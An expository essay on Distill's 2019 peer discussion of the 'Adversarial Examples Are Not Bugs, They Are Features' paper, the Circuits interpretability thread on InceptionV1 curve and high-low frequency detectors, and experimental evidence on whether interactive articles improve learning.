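The idea for the discussion came from Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who discusses papers on a personal blog. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Distill thought an organised forum would encourage more people to put effort into other researchers' work than private blog posts did, and would let everyone respond before the final version appeared.

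Olah and Ludwig Schubert, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*, organised the discussion. They invited some people who were already working on the paper's results and others for their expertise. Olah edited the comments, and Schubert assembled the responses. The comments were signed, and some contributors were in close contact. Goh and Nakkiran, two commenters who worked at OpenAI, thanked Olah and each other for technical help.

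The main page briefly summarizes six comments, each with a short answer from the paper's authors. Each comment also has its own page, which ends with the full reply, and its own citation, so commenters get credit for a publication. The paper's six authors, all at MIT, collected their replies on a separate page, cited as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Distill first asked whether the results would replicate, since researchers in this field can easily test a defence against a weak attack by accident. Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but they rebuilt the wrong-label experiment independently and got it to work. Nobody reported a failed replication, which Distill credited partly to the MIT group's release of its code, models and data.

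### Does the wrong-label experiment prove the claim?

Gabriel Goh suspected that the altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. The MIT group's reply shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half the cats and half the dogs get the label "cat", which moves the feature to 1.1 for those cats and −0.9 for those dogs. The feature then averages (1.1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", a small difference that a network could learn from. Under the fixed rule, every cat gets the label "dog" and ends at 0.9, so the feature is strongly associated with the wrong label.

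Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on robust features alone. The classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the random-label set, and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the original paper's score for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5% is more than a third of the paper's CIFAR-10 score of 63.3%. Goh's method gives only a lower bound on leakage, so the random-label result needs caution. The fixed-rule result, on which the paper's argument mainly rests, held up well in the test.

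Eric Wallace challenged the interpretation in a different way in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019). Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace also trained a network to read handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

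Wallace concluded that the altered pixels are not needed. A trained network's wrong labels contain information about that network, and a new network can learn some of its behaviour from them. This is called model distillation, and it is unrelated to the distillation of ideas in *Research Debt*. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this supports their view. If the first network has learned that green backgrounds suggest frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network will learn the same useful clue. They also objected that such wrong labels are not always enough, and cited Preetum Nakkiran's comment as proof.

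### Bugs exist too

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the attack minimises the sum of two errors:

L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, right class)

The first term pushes the target network *f* towards the wrong class. The second keeps ten other networks *fᵢ*, trained from different random starting points, on the right class. Changes that would fool networks in general raise the second term, so the attack is left with changes that exploit quirks of *f*. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, moving each label to the next class in the list. The table shows results for attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range.

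| Result | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images, a new network gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images, a new network gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fool the target network just as reliably, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real photographs. It learns to recognize what the images visibly show, but with the wrong labels. Nakkiran concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one looks for them, since the standard attack finds features but "bugs are abundant as well".

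A second experiment used all-black and all-white images with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the images had wrong labels. A simple rule can separate the two colours even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training data. The images had no fragile patterns, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

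Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples while networks also rely on fragile but useful patterns. This is reasonable, and their experiment supports it, but the paper's title makes the stronger claim. They later added a footnote to the paper citing Nakkiran's counterexample.

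Nakkiran also called the paper's definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has such features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) identifies a similar flaw, using linear features that separate trucks from frogs. None of the basic patterns in the images was both useful and fragile, so Goh built such features in two ways. The first combines many weak, fragile patterns into a useful, fragile feature, which is close to what the MIT group had in mind. The second mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one, and the result also satisfies the definition even though its useful part is robust.

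The MIT group conceded the point about the definition but argued that the experiment rules out the second kind. If the features were of that kind, an attack would change only the useless part of the mixture. The fixed rule would then pair the useful part with the wrong label, and the new network would fail on ordinary photographs, but it scored 43.7% on them. Goh agreed, and described finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

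### Other kinds of robustness, and pictures

Justin Gilmer of Google Brain and Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley thought the paper had rediscovered a special case of networks' well-known reliance on superficial correlations. They cited a network that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories using only fine detail that looks plain grey to people. They also warned that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, makes it robust to only some changes. In one test it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The MIT group agreed that tiny pixel changes are a small part of the problem, but said most researchers had seen weakness to noise as a defect that better models would remove.

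Reiichiro Nakano's comment, *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (2019), is the closest to Distill's earlier articles. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by adjusting its pixels until a network's activations match those for the painting. The method works well with the older VGG network and badly with the newer ResNet. Ilyas and colleagues had found that VGG learned least from a ResNet's non-robust features, so Nakano guessed that those features were making the results worse. Replacing an ordinary ResNet's weights with those of an adversarially trained one, and changing nothing else, greatly improved the results. Readers can choose a photograph and a painting and compare the networks.

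Nakano suggested that random shifts and rotations also help by destroying fragile patterns and leaving the visible ones. This would explain a step that *Feature Visualization* had justified mainly by its results. Nakano also noted that feature visualization works on adversarially trained networks without such tricks.

The explanation for VGG was less convincing, since another old network, AlexNet, was more robust than VGG but was known for poor style transfer. The MIT group replied with new experiments, in which AlexNet did work when they used its early layers. The early layers of both old networks were also almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* later traced ResNet's difficulty to its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Robust training helps, but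 robustness may not be the reason VGG works.

### What a student gains

The paper now mentions Goh's and Nakkiran's objections in a few footnotes and a remark. Students can learn from these that exceptions exist, but they need to read the comments to see how someone builds one. A good exercise is to stop before Nakkiran's results, write down what a network trained on the new images will do, and then check. The MIT group's altered datasets are public, so students can also repeat the original experiment.

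Nakkiran's comment also shows how to reason from an old result to a new one. A network trained on dogs altered towards "frog" and labelled "frog" still recognises many ordinary dogs as dogs. If every label is moved back one place in the list of classes, the altered dogs are labelled "dog" again, and the trained network's answers move back one place too. An attacker could therefore alter the training images invisibly, leave every label correct, and make the network choose the previous class 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds, for example. The discussion is harder for beginners than *Feature Visualization* because the comments assume that readers know the paper and its notation.

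Distill was struck by how much work the commenters did, some of whom spent weeks on experiments. In 2021 it wrote that reviewers would spend "orders of magnitude more energy" on a paper that mattered to the community if others treated their work as a scientific contribution. It proposed concentrating review on controversial and important papers. The 2019 discussion was a favourable test of the format, because Distill had chosen a famous paper and invited people who already cared about it.

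NeurIPS accepted *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) through ordinary review. One reviewer asked how the method avoids overfitting to the selected features. The meta-review, only a few lines long, notes that all the reviewers agreed early on the paper's merits and requests revisions. The paper was judged good in both processes, but the Distill discussion gave readers much more to learn from.

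There is little sign that other journals copied the format. Distill reused part of it in the Circuits thread by publishing comments alongside articles, and Anthropic later attached outside researchers' comments to some of its articles.

### Later answers, including superposition

Later researchers have continued to argue about whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn from images without labels. Robust features worked almost as well as the original photographs, but non-robust features were hardly usable. This suggests that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on both the training method and the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) follows Nakkiran in separating adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that are bugs.

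A third explanation comes from interpretability. In a network with superposition, feature directions overlap. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 others. One of them active at strength 1 adds only 0.1 to the feature's reading, which the network can ignore. An attacker who activates all 20 at strength 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the feature itself were active at strength 1.

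Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a strong attack raised the number of active sparse autoencoder features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. They think the wrong-label experiment works because attacks activate interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on real photographs. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much superposition contributes to its vulnerability.

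In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small networks to calculate the best attack. The calculated attacks closely matched those found by a standard search, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had room to store every class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks made for one network fooled a second 5% of the time when the training data let each network arrange its features freely, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced both into the same arrangement. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed this transfer to fragile patterns in the data. In the new account, whether a pattern is fragile or robust depends on how the network stores it.

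Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them. Nakkiran's black and white images support the second claim. The task needs only one feature, so it is hard to see how superposition could explain why the network failed.

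## The Circuits thread, 2020 to 2021

After the 2019 discussion article, which collected comments on a finished paper, Distill experimented with publishing research in progress in the Circuits thread. The contributors wanted to understand every neuron in InceptionV1 and its connections. The thread's opening essay, *Zoom In*, set out the assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability.

### Three claims and a warning from biology

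Most interpretability researchers at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed to study individual neurons and weights, much as biologists began to study cells once they had microscopes. They based this programme on three claims.

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
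- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block. He also thought that cells form much as crystals do, which was wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even at the risk of a similar mistake.

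Researchers could still study circuits without universality, but they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If the same features form across models, researchers can instead catalogue them in a kind of "periodic table".

### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

The main example is a family of ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover most orientations. Curves fall between edges, which researchers agreed that networks detect, and objects such as ears, which sceptics doubted that they detect. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) adds that artificial curves are easy to draw and that only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels, which makes them unusually convenient to study.

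Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, and suggest using the same seven to test claims about other features.

1. Images optimized to activate the neurons always contain curves, even when the program rewards variety.
2. The training photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves.
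3. The neurons respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When someone gradually rotates a photograph of a curve, one neuron's activation falls as the next neuron's rises.
5. The weights from earlier neurons amount to a sensible method of detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
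7. Setting the weights by hand, based on this understanding, produces neurons that behave much like the originals.

The arguments make up for each other's weaknesses. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so a viewer might take it for a clock detector, but drawn curves that look nothing like clocks also activate it.

Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated neuron 3b:379, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. The strongest activations nearly all came from curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

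The researchers argued that strong activations matter more than their number suggests. If a neuron outputs 100 for 1% of images and 1 for another 10%, the strong activations provide 91% of its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379. Many of the other images contained faint curves, which the researchers found by making pictures of the earlier activations that had affected the neuron. They concluded that the neuron was better than a person at spotting these curves. However, the neurons that feed 3b:379 include many line and curve detectors, so a false alarm would probably also look like a curve in such a picture.

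Some of the drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes to one could move the activation by several standard deviations.

### How to read a grid of weights

A curve detector in layer 3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in layer 3a. The connection is a 5-by-5 convolution, so each pair of neurons has 25 weights, one for each position of the earlier neuron relative to the later one. When two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights and zeros. This grid is an invented example for an arch detector.

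| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 at the five positions along an arch that matches the positive weights, the later neuron receives 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. If the arch is one row lower, the total is −1 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = −3, which ReLU replaces with 0. A straight line along row 2 activates the earlier neuron only weakly, say at 0.3, and gives 0.3 × (−1 + 2 + 3 + 2 − 1) = 1.5. So the later neuron responds strongly only when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one.

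Earlier neurons that detect the opposite curve have negative weights along the arch, so they inhibit the later neuron. A curve detector with a different orientation has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. This property, which the thread calls equivariance, saves a lot of work, because anyone who understands one neuron in the family largely understands the others.

The published grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 has an extra 1-by-1 convolution between the two neurons, and Olah and colleagues multiplied its weights into the grid, leaving out one ReLU. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

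### A curve detector written by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the last of the seven arguments in *Curve Circuits*. Instead of training a network, they set roughly 50,000 weights by hand, using a small program to fill them in. The resulting five-layer network combines edge detectors into detectors for lines and small curves, and combines those into curve detectors.

The researchers compared the two networks by measuring how their neurons respond to drawn curves of various radii and orientations. They reported that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones", a qualitative description. The hand-written network handles varied colours and textures less well, so drawn curves are an easier test for it than photographs. Even so, this is the strongest of the seven arguments, since a wrong account of the weights would probably not have produced working curve detectors.

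### A feature nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. People can easily guess that a vision network detects curves, but the researchers had not expected these neurons. Finding them suggests that the method is not limited to features researchers already have in mind.

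The researchers factorized the weights from earlier layers and found the same two groups of neurons behind each detector. One group responds to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, both largely regardless of orientation. Each detector combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement. In simplified form, a detector for fine detail on the left computes

(detail on left − detail on right) + (smoothness on right − smoothness on left)

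A sharp bird to the left of a blurred sky gives (1 − 0) + (1 − 0) = 2. A photograph that is sharp all over gives (1 − 1) + (0 − 0) = 0.

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to the detectors help detect boundaries. Later neurons often respond in much the same way whichever side has the detail, which makes sense because an object has an edge in either case.

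### A car stored in dog detectors

Olah and colleagues explained superposition with a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its view and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This suggested that polysemantic neurons like 4e:55 are not caused by an inability to tell their subjects apart, since the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them.

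Olah and colleagues thought that representing cars with neurons that mainly detect dogs saves neurons for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. In this invented example, neurons A, B and C each detect a different kind of dog, and a car activates all three at 0.5. A later layer calculates a car score, A + B + C − 1, and a score for the first kind of dog, A − B − C, and replaces negative scores with 0.

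| Photograph | A | B | C | Car score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Three neurons store four features, and the later layer can recover the car and the dog when they appear separately. When they appear together, the car score is three times too high and the dog score is half what it should be.

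The saving can be much larger in a real layer. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In 2020 this explanation was a conjecture based on a few examples, and Anthropic's researchers later tested it in a toy model.

### How the thread worked

Ten neurons are an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper, so Distill invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, at an earlier stage of research than its full papers. It planned to publish critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields among these articles. Contributors talked in an open channel on the chat service Slack, where newcomers could ask for small projects. Distill's Slack had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* appeared and more than 600 by January 2021. People who had written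 earlier articles decided which new ones to include, and an uninvolved editor settled any disagreements.

Distill thought the thread format might be great or terrible, and planned to try two threads before judging it. The Circuits thread grew to nine articles, but its index lists no separate comments and lacks two planned articles. One was a closer study of how InceptionV1 combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responds to both. The other was the third part of the curve study, which would have tested universality directly by comparing models.

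The format suits students because they can follow one question from start to finish. *Curve Detectors* covers what the neurons do, and *Curve Circuits* explains how the network builds them. With some photographs, readers can also guess what activated the neuron before switching to a picture that shows it.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the thread picked a few convenient neurons in one vision model. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. At one month for every ten neurons, studying the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years. They replied that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance, and that OpenAI's Microscope website shows a neuron's optimized images and top photographs within seconds. But a glance gives much weaker evidence than the seven arguments, and Zimmermann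 and colleagues later found that people learn little from such images about a neuron's moderate activations.

Labels also depend on judgement, and Cammarata and colleagues gave neuron 4a:406 as an example of how subjective interpretability can be. It looks like a curve detector that, oddly, also responds at two other angles. But in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so they preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

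Olah and colleagues expected critics to say that such research is too qualitative to count as science. Other researchers wanted to judge interpretability by benchmarks or user studies, but they wanted to treat it as a natural science. They pointed out that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through them. This precedent shows that qualitative research can matter, but Schwann's mistake about crystals was qualitative too, so the case for circuits has to rest on tests such as the hand-written network.

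Some early readers doubted that networks divide into neat parts, and compared networks to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A single cell's next step is easy to predict, but there is no obvious shortcut for predicting the grid a million steps ahead. Very deep networks with residual connections might likewise change their data gradually, with no distinct steps. Another worry was that researchers might explain 95% of a network and miss something important in the remaining 5%.

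Others replied that trained networks are not arbitrary computations, because they learn from a world full of recurring structures such as trees and cars and probably reflect that structure. One proposal was to rebuild the understood part of a network from scratch and measure how much worse it performs. *Curve Circuits* rebuilt only one family of neurons, and Olah and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. It is therefore still reasonable to doubt that whole networks divide into neat parts, even if curve detectors are real.

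### Do the same features form elsewhere?

*Zoom In* described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. Olah and colleagues had noticed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks. They wanted proof that the features were the same and not merely correlated, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector might be, and they wanted to see the same pattern of weights between features in each network.

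*High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closest to this standard within the thread. It reported these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the weights also showed the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas. ResNetV2-50 has residual connections, so the result partly answers the worry about such networks.

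All of these are convolutional networks, so their shared design might explain the similarity. Vision transformers process images with attention instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each detector responds to a particular angle, and together they cover the full range.

Olah and colleagues had also written that discovering a feature in artificial networks and then finding it in animals would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in mouse visual cortex and trained a network to predict their responses. For each neuron, they used the network to make 20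 images that were as different from one another as possible but should all activate the neuron strongly. They then showed such images to the mice and confirmed that the neurons responded.

For many neurons, the area of the image that affected them had two parts. One part responded to a texture even when the texture shifted, and the other responded only to a fixed pattern. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture had finer detail than the pattern. Ding and colleagues wrote that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The match is not exact, because nobody described the artificial detectors as having a shifting half and a fixed half. The finding that nearly all the neurons responded most to object boundaries came from the predictive network, not from recordings.

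The ten curve-detecting neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations. Neurons that respond to two different curves partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found features that fill several of them. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature, and the double-curve feature weakened as Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time. This suggests that the neuron was polysemantic because of superposition.

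*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, used a method that can represent a feature as a small group of directions instead of just one. A single group was active for curves of every orientation, and its activations formed one continuous loop as the curve rotated. The ten neurons and Gorton's features each respond to a slice of this loop. The loop also has a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which Fel and colleagues used to explain why some curve neurons also respond to the opposite curve.

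The claim that "features correspond to directions" is therefore too simple for curves, although the network clearly does represent them in a form people can understand. This also affects tests of universality, because two networks could contain the same loop while their neurons divide it at different angles. Comparing single neurons would then understate how similar the networks are.

Most of this evidence for universality comes from the early layers of vision models. Whether it holds in language models is a more open question. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) still calls universality a conjecture, and argues that sparse autoencoders have only recently become good enough to test it in language models.

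## Do readers learn more from interactive articles?

The contributors to the Circuits thread, like Distill's earlier authors, expected readers to understand more if they could operate the figures. Experiments comparing interactive texts with static ones have given mixed results. Readers usually enjoy the interactive version more, and some trials found modest gains on quizzes, but a trial with 605 people found no significant advantage over a static copy of the same tutorial. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a Distill article.

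### The 2020 review

In September 2020, Distill published a case for its own format, *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues). The researchers examined sixty interactive articles and looked for research that would explain why the articles' techniques might work. They identified five benefits, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

| Claimed benefit | Typical technique | Main evidence |
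|---|---|---|
| Connecting people and data | Animation and attractive design | Separate studies of design, attention and learning |
| Making systems playful | Simulations with adjustable settings | Mostly examples, plus research on combining words and pictures |
| Prompting self-reflection | Asking for a prediction, or giving a quiz | Controlled experiments |
| Personalizing reading | Using the reader's location, or letting the reader set the pace | Studies of personalized text and of lessons split into short parts |
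| Reducing cognitive load | Showing details only on request | Established design practice and examples |

The evidence for self-reflection is the strongest. Students who explain material to themselves tend to learn more, and quizzes improve later recall, especially if students then get the correct answers. But neither technique requires an interactive figure, since a printed textbook can include questions with answers on the next page.

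The first benefit depends on three links. Readers who like the look of an article have a more positive attitude towards it, that attitude leads them to spend more time on it, and time spent predicts learning. Each link has some support, but the combined effect is likely to be weaker than any single link. If each link were a correlation of 0.3, and nothing else connected design with learning, design and learning would correlate at only about 0.03 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

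Hohman and Conlen had founded a magazine of interactive articles, the Parametric Press, so they were not neutral, but they did report some findings that weaken their case. For example, researchers disagree about whether animation conveys information better than a well-designed static picture, and readers do not necessarily remember data better after seeing other people's guesses about it. In one of Storybench's *Behind the Scenes Interviews*, Hohman said the techniques "show a moderate boost in information retention". Conlen wrote in 2021 that there was still little evidence about whether interactive articles work, partly because large newspapers rarely share their data on readers.

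### How many readers use the figures

Readers can learn from a figure's interactivity only if they use it. In *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*, Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) recorded what visitors did in three articles on the open web. Conlen had built the software for writing such articles, which made it possible to log every change a reader made to a figure. None of the three appeared in Distill, but one, a guide to drawing complicated data in two dimensions, is close to Distill's subject. The paper's results are for desktop computers, except in the first row.

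| | Musical rhythm | Dimensionality reduction | Guitar tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits on all devices | 10,000 | 7,055 | 55,193 |
| Median time on the page | 86 seconds | 116 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Readers who reached the end | 73% | 76% | 45% |
| Use of the main figure | 85% played a rhythm | Median reader pointed at 4 artworks | Median reader plucked a string 22 times |
| Use of a more demanding part | Median reader switched between the two rhythms 6 times | Median reader never moved the slider | 14% played an example of beat frequencies |

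Most readers used the main figures, which is evidence against the common rule of thumb in journalism that few readers use interactive features. The New York Times had reported that only a fraction of its readers did, and many designers gave up on interactivity as a result. Conlen found that readers are willing to interact when a figure is central to the article's message.

The demanding parts did much worse. The slider in the guide to dimensionality reduction changed how the program arranged pictures of artworks on the page, and readers could point at an artwork to see its details. Only about 5% of readers alternated between moving the slider and pointing at artworks, so very few studied what the slider did. The log made it clear that the figure had not worked as intended, which a count of visitors would not have done.

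Logs don't measure learning, since a reader may have understood the text without touching the slider, or tuned the guitar for ten minutes and learned nothing about sound. The short visits still matter for interpreting the trials below, because participants in those trials were paid and had to study for a minimum time. A format that helps people who study for half an hour may do little for someone who leaves after 80 seconds.

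### Enjoyment and confidence

Readers' opinions favour interactive formats in most studies. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page that runs GPT-2 in the reader's browser and shows how it chooses the next token. In an early test, 145 people tried both the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. In a later trial, people who used the tool found it more enjoyable and easier to understand than others found a blog post or a video.

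Readers' confidence is a poorer guide to what they learned. In the later trial, people who watched the video thought they had understood about as much as people who used the tool, but did worse on the quiz. One rated their own understanding 4 out of 5 but said that "when I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details". Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth story can give an illusion of understanding. Readers who praise interactive articles, including Distill's, may likewise overestimate what they learned from a figure they enjoyed.

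### Recall

Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested an idea from a New York Times feature in which readers draw a trend line before they see the real one. They divided 378 people recruited online into nine groups of 42. Each participant studied a chart or text showing how different ethnic and income groups in two US states had voted in 2008.

Some participants only looked at the data, while others typed an explanation of it, predicted part of it before seeing it, or did both. One of the chart groups also received feedback showing the gap between its predictions and the real figures. Participants who predicted, explained or did both recalled and understood the data better than those who only looked. In further experiments on other topics, the techniques improved recall when participants had little or moderate prior knowledge of the subject.

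Predicting helped people who saw charts but not people who read the numbers as text. A chart can show a person's guess beside the real value, so the error is visible at once, but a reader of text has to work it out. Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017), in *Imagining Replications*, used a similar technique to teach readers how uncertain experimental results are, and also found that graphical prediction improved recall.

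These results support one kind of interaction, but they do not show that sliders help readers learn. The participants who typed an explanation beside an unchanging chart also improved, so the benefit seems to come from having to think about the data. Many Distill figures show the answer as soon as the reader moves a control. A teacher who assigns Goh's article on momentum could ask students to write down which direction will slow down before moving the slider.

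Google tested a much larger change to a text in 2025. Its experimental program Learn Your Way uses AI to turn a textbook chapter into a simplified text with quizzes, slides, an audio lesson and other formats, adapted to the pupil's school year and interests. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that Google ran with a research company. Sixty pupils aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area studied a chapter on how the brain develops in adolescence. Half used the program and half read the original chapter as a PDF.

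| | Learn Your Way | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average study time | 30 min 49 s | 22 min 5 s |
| Test straight afterwards, out of 12 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Test 3 to 7 days later, out of 6 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Each difference is about half a standard deviation, which would be a useful gain in a school. Heldreth and colleagues report effect sizes of r = 0.24 and r = 0.25, between small and medium by the usual convention. The *p*-values, the chance of a difference at least this large if the formats were equally good, were 0.029 and 0.03. But these come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the program did better. Ordinary two-sided tests would give about 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

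The program's users also studied about 40% longer. Heldreth and colleagues found that study time did not predict scores within either group, but with 30 pupils in each group they could easily have missed an effect. All the program's users took quizzes with feedback, and quizzes alone improve recall. Pupils who used extra formats such as slides did not score significantly higher than those who used only the text and its quizzes. So the trial is some evidence for the whole package, but the quizzes may explain much of the result.

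### Understanding

In April 2026, Cho and colleagues presented the trial closest to Distill's subject. They recruited people who wanted to know how text-generating AI works but understood little or nothing about it. Each person had up to 45 minutes with one of three resources: Transformer Explainer, Jay Alammar's illustrated blog post on GPT-2, or a popular series of videos from the channel 3Blue1Brown. The researchers trimmed the post and the videos to remove material irrelevant to the six topics they planned to test. Everyone then answered seven multiple-choice questions without access to the resources.

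Users of the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, about five of the seven. They scored significantly higher than both the blog group and the video group (*p* = 0.021 for each comparison). These tests were also one-sided, but the doubled *p*-values, about 0.04, are still below 0.05.

The results on individual questions fit the idea that the interactive parts caused the gain. The tool's users did significantly better than blog readers on how a model turns scores into a choice of token, which they could explore with sliders. They did worse on the layers that process each token separately, the only topic without its own interactive figure. Each group had only 30 people, so results for single questions are uncertain.

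The trial has other weaknesses. The tool's makers ran the trial, and two of the three instructors who chose the topics were among the paper's authors. The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, including those who spent five minutes or less on the material or failed simple questions about it. This was reasonable for a study of motivated learners, but the median visitor in Conlen's data would have been excluded. The quiz came straight after the study session and left out the detailed mathematics, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted or would help someone read a paper on transformers.

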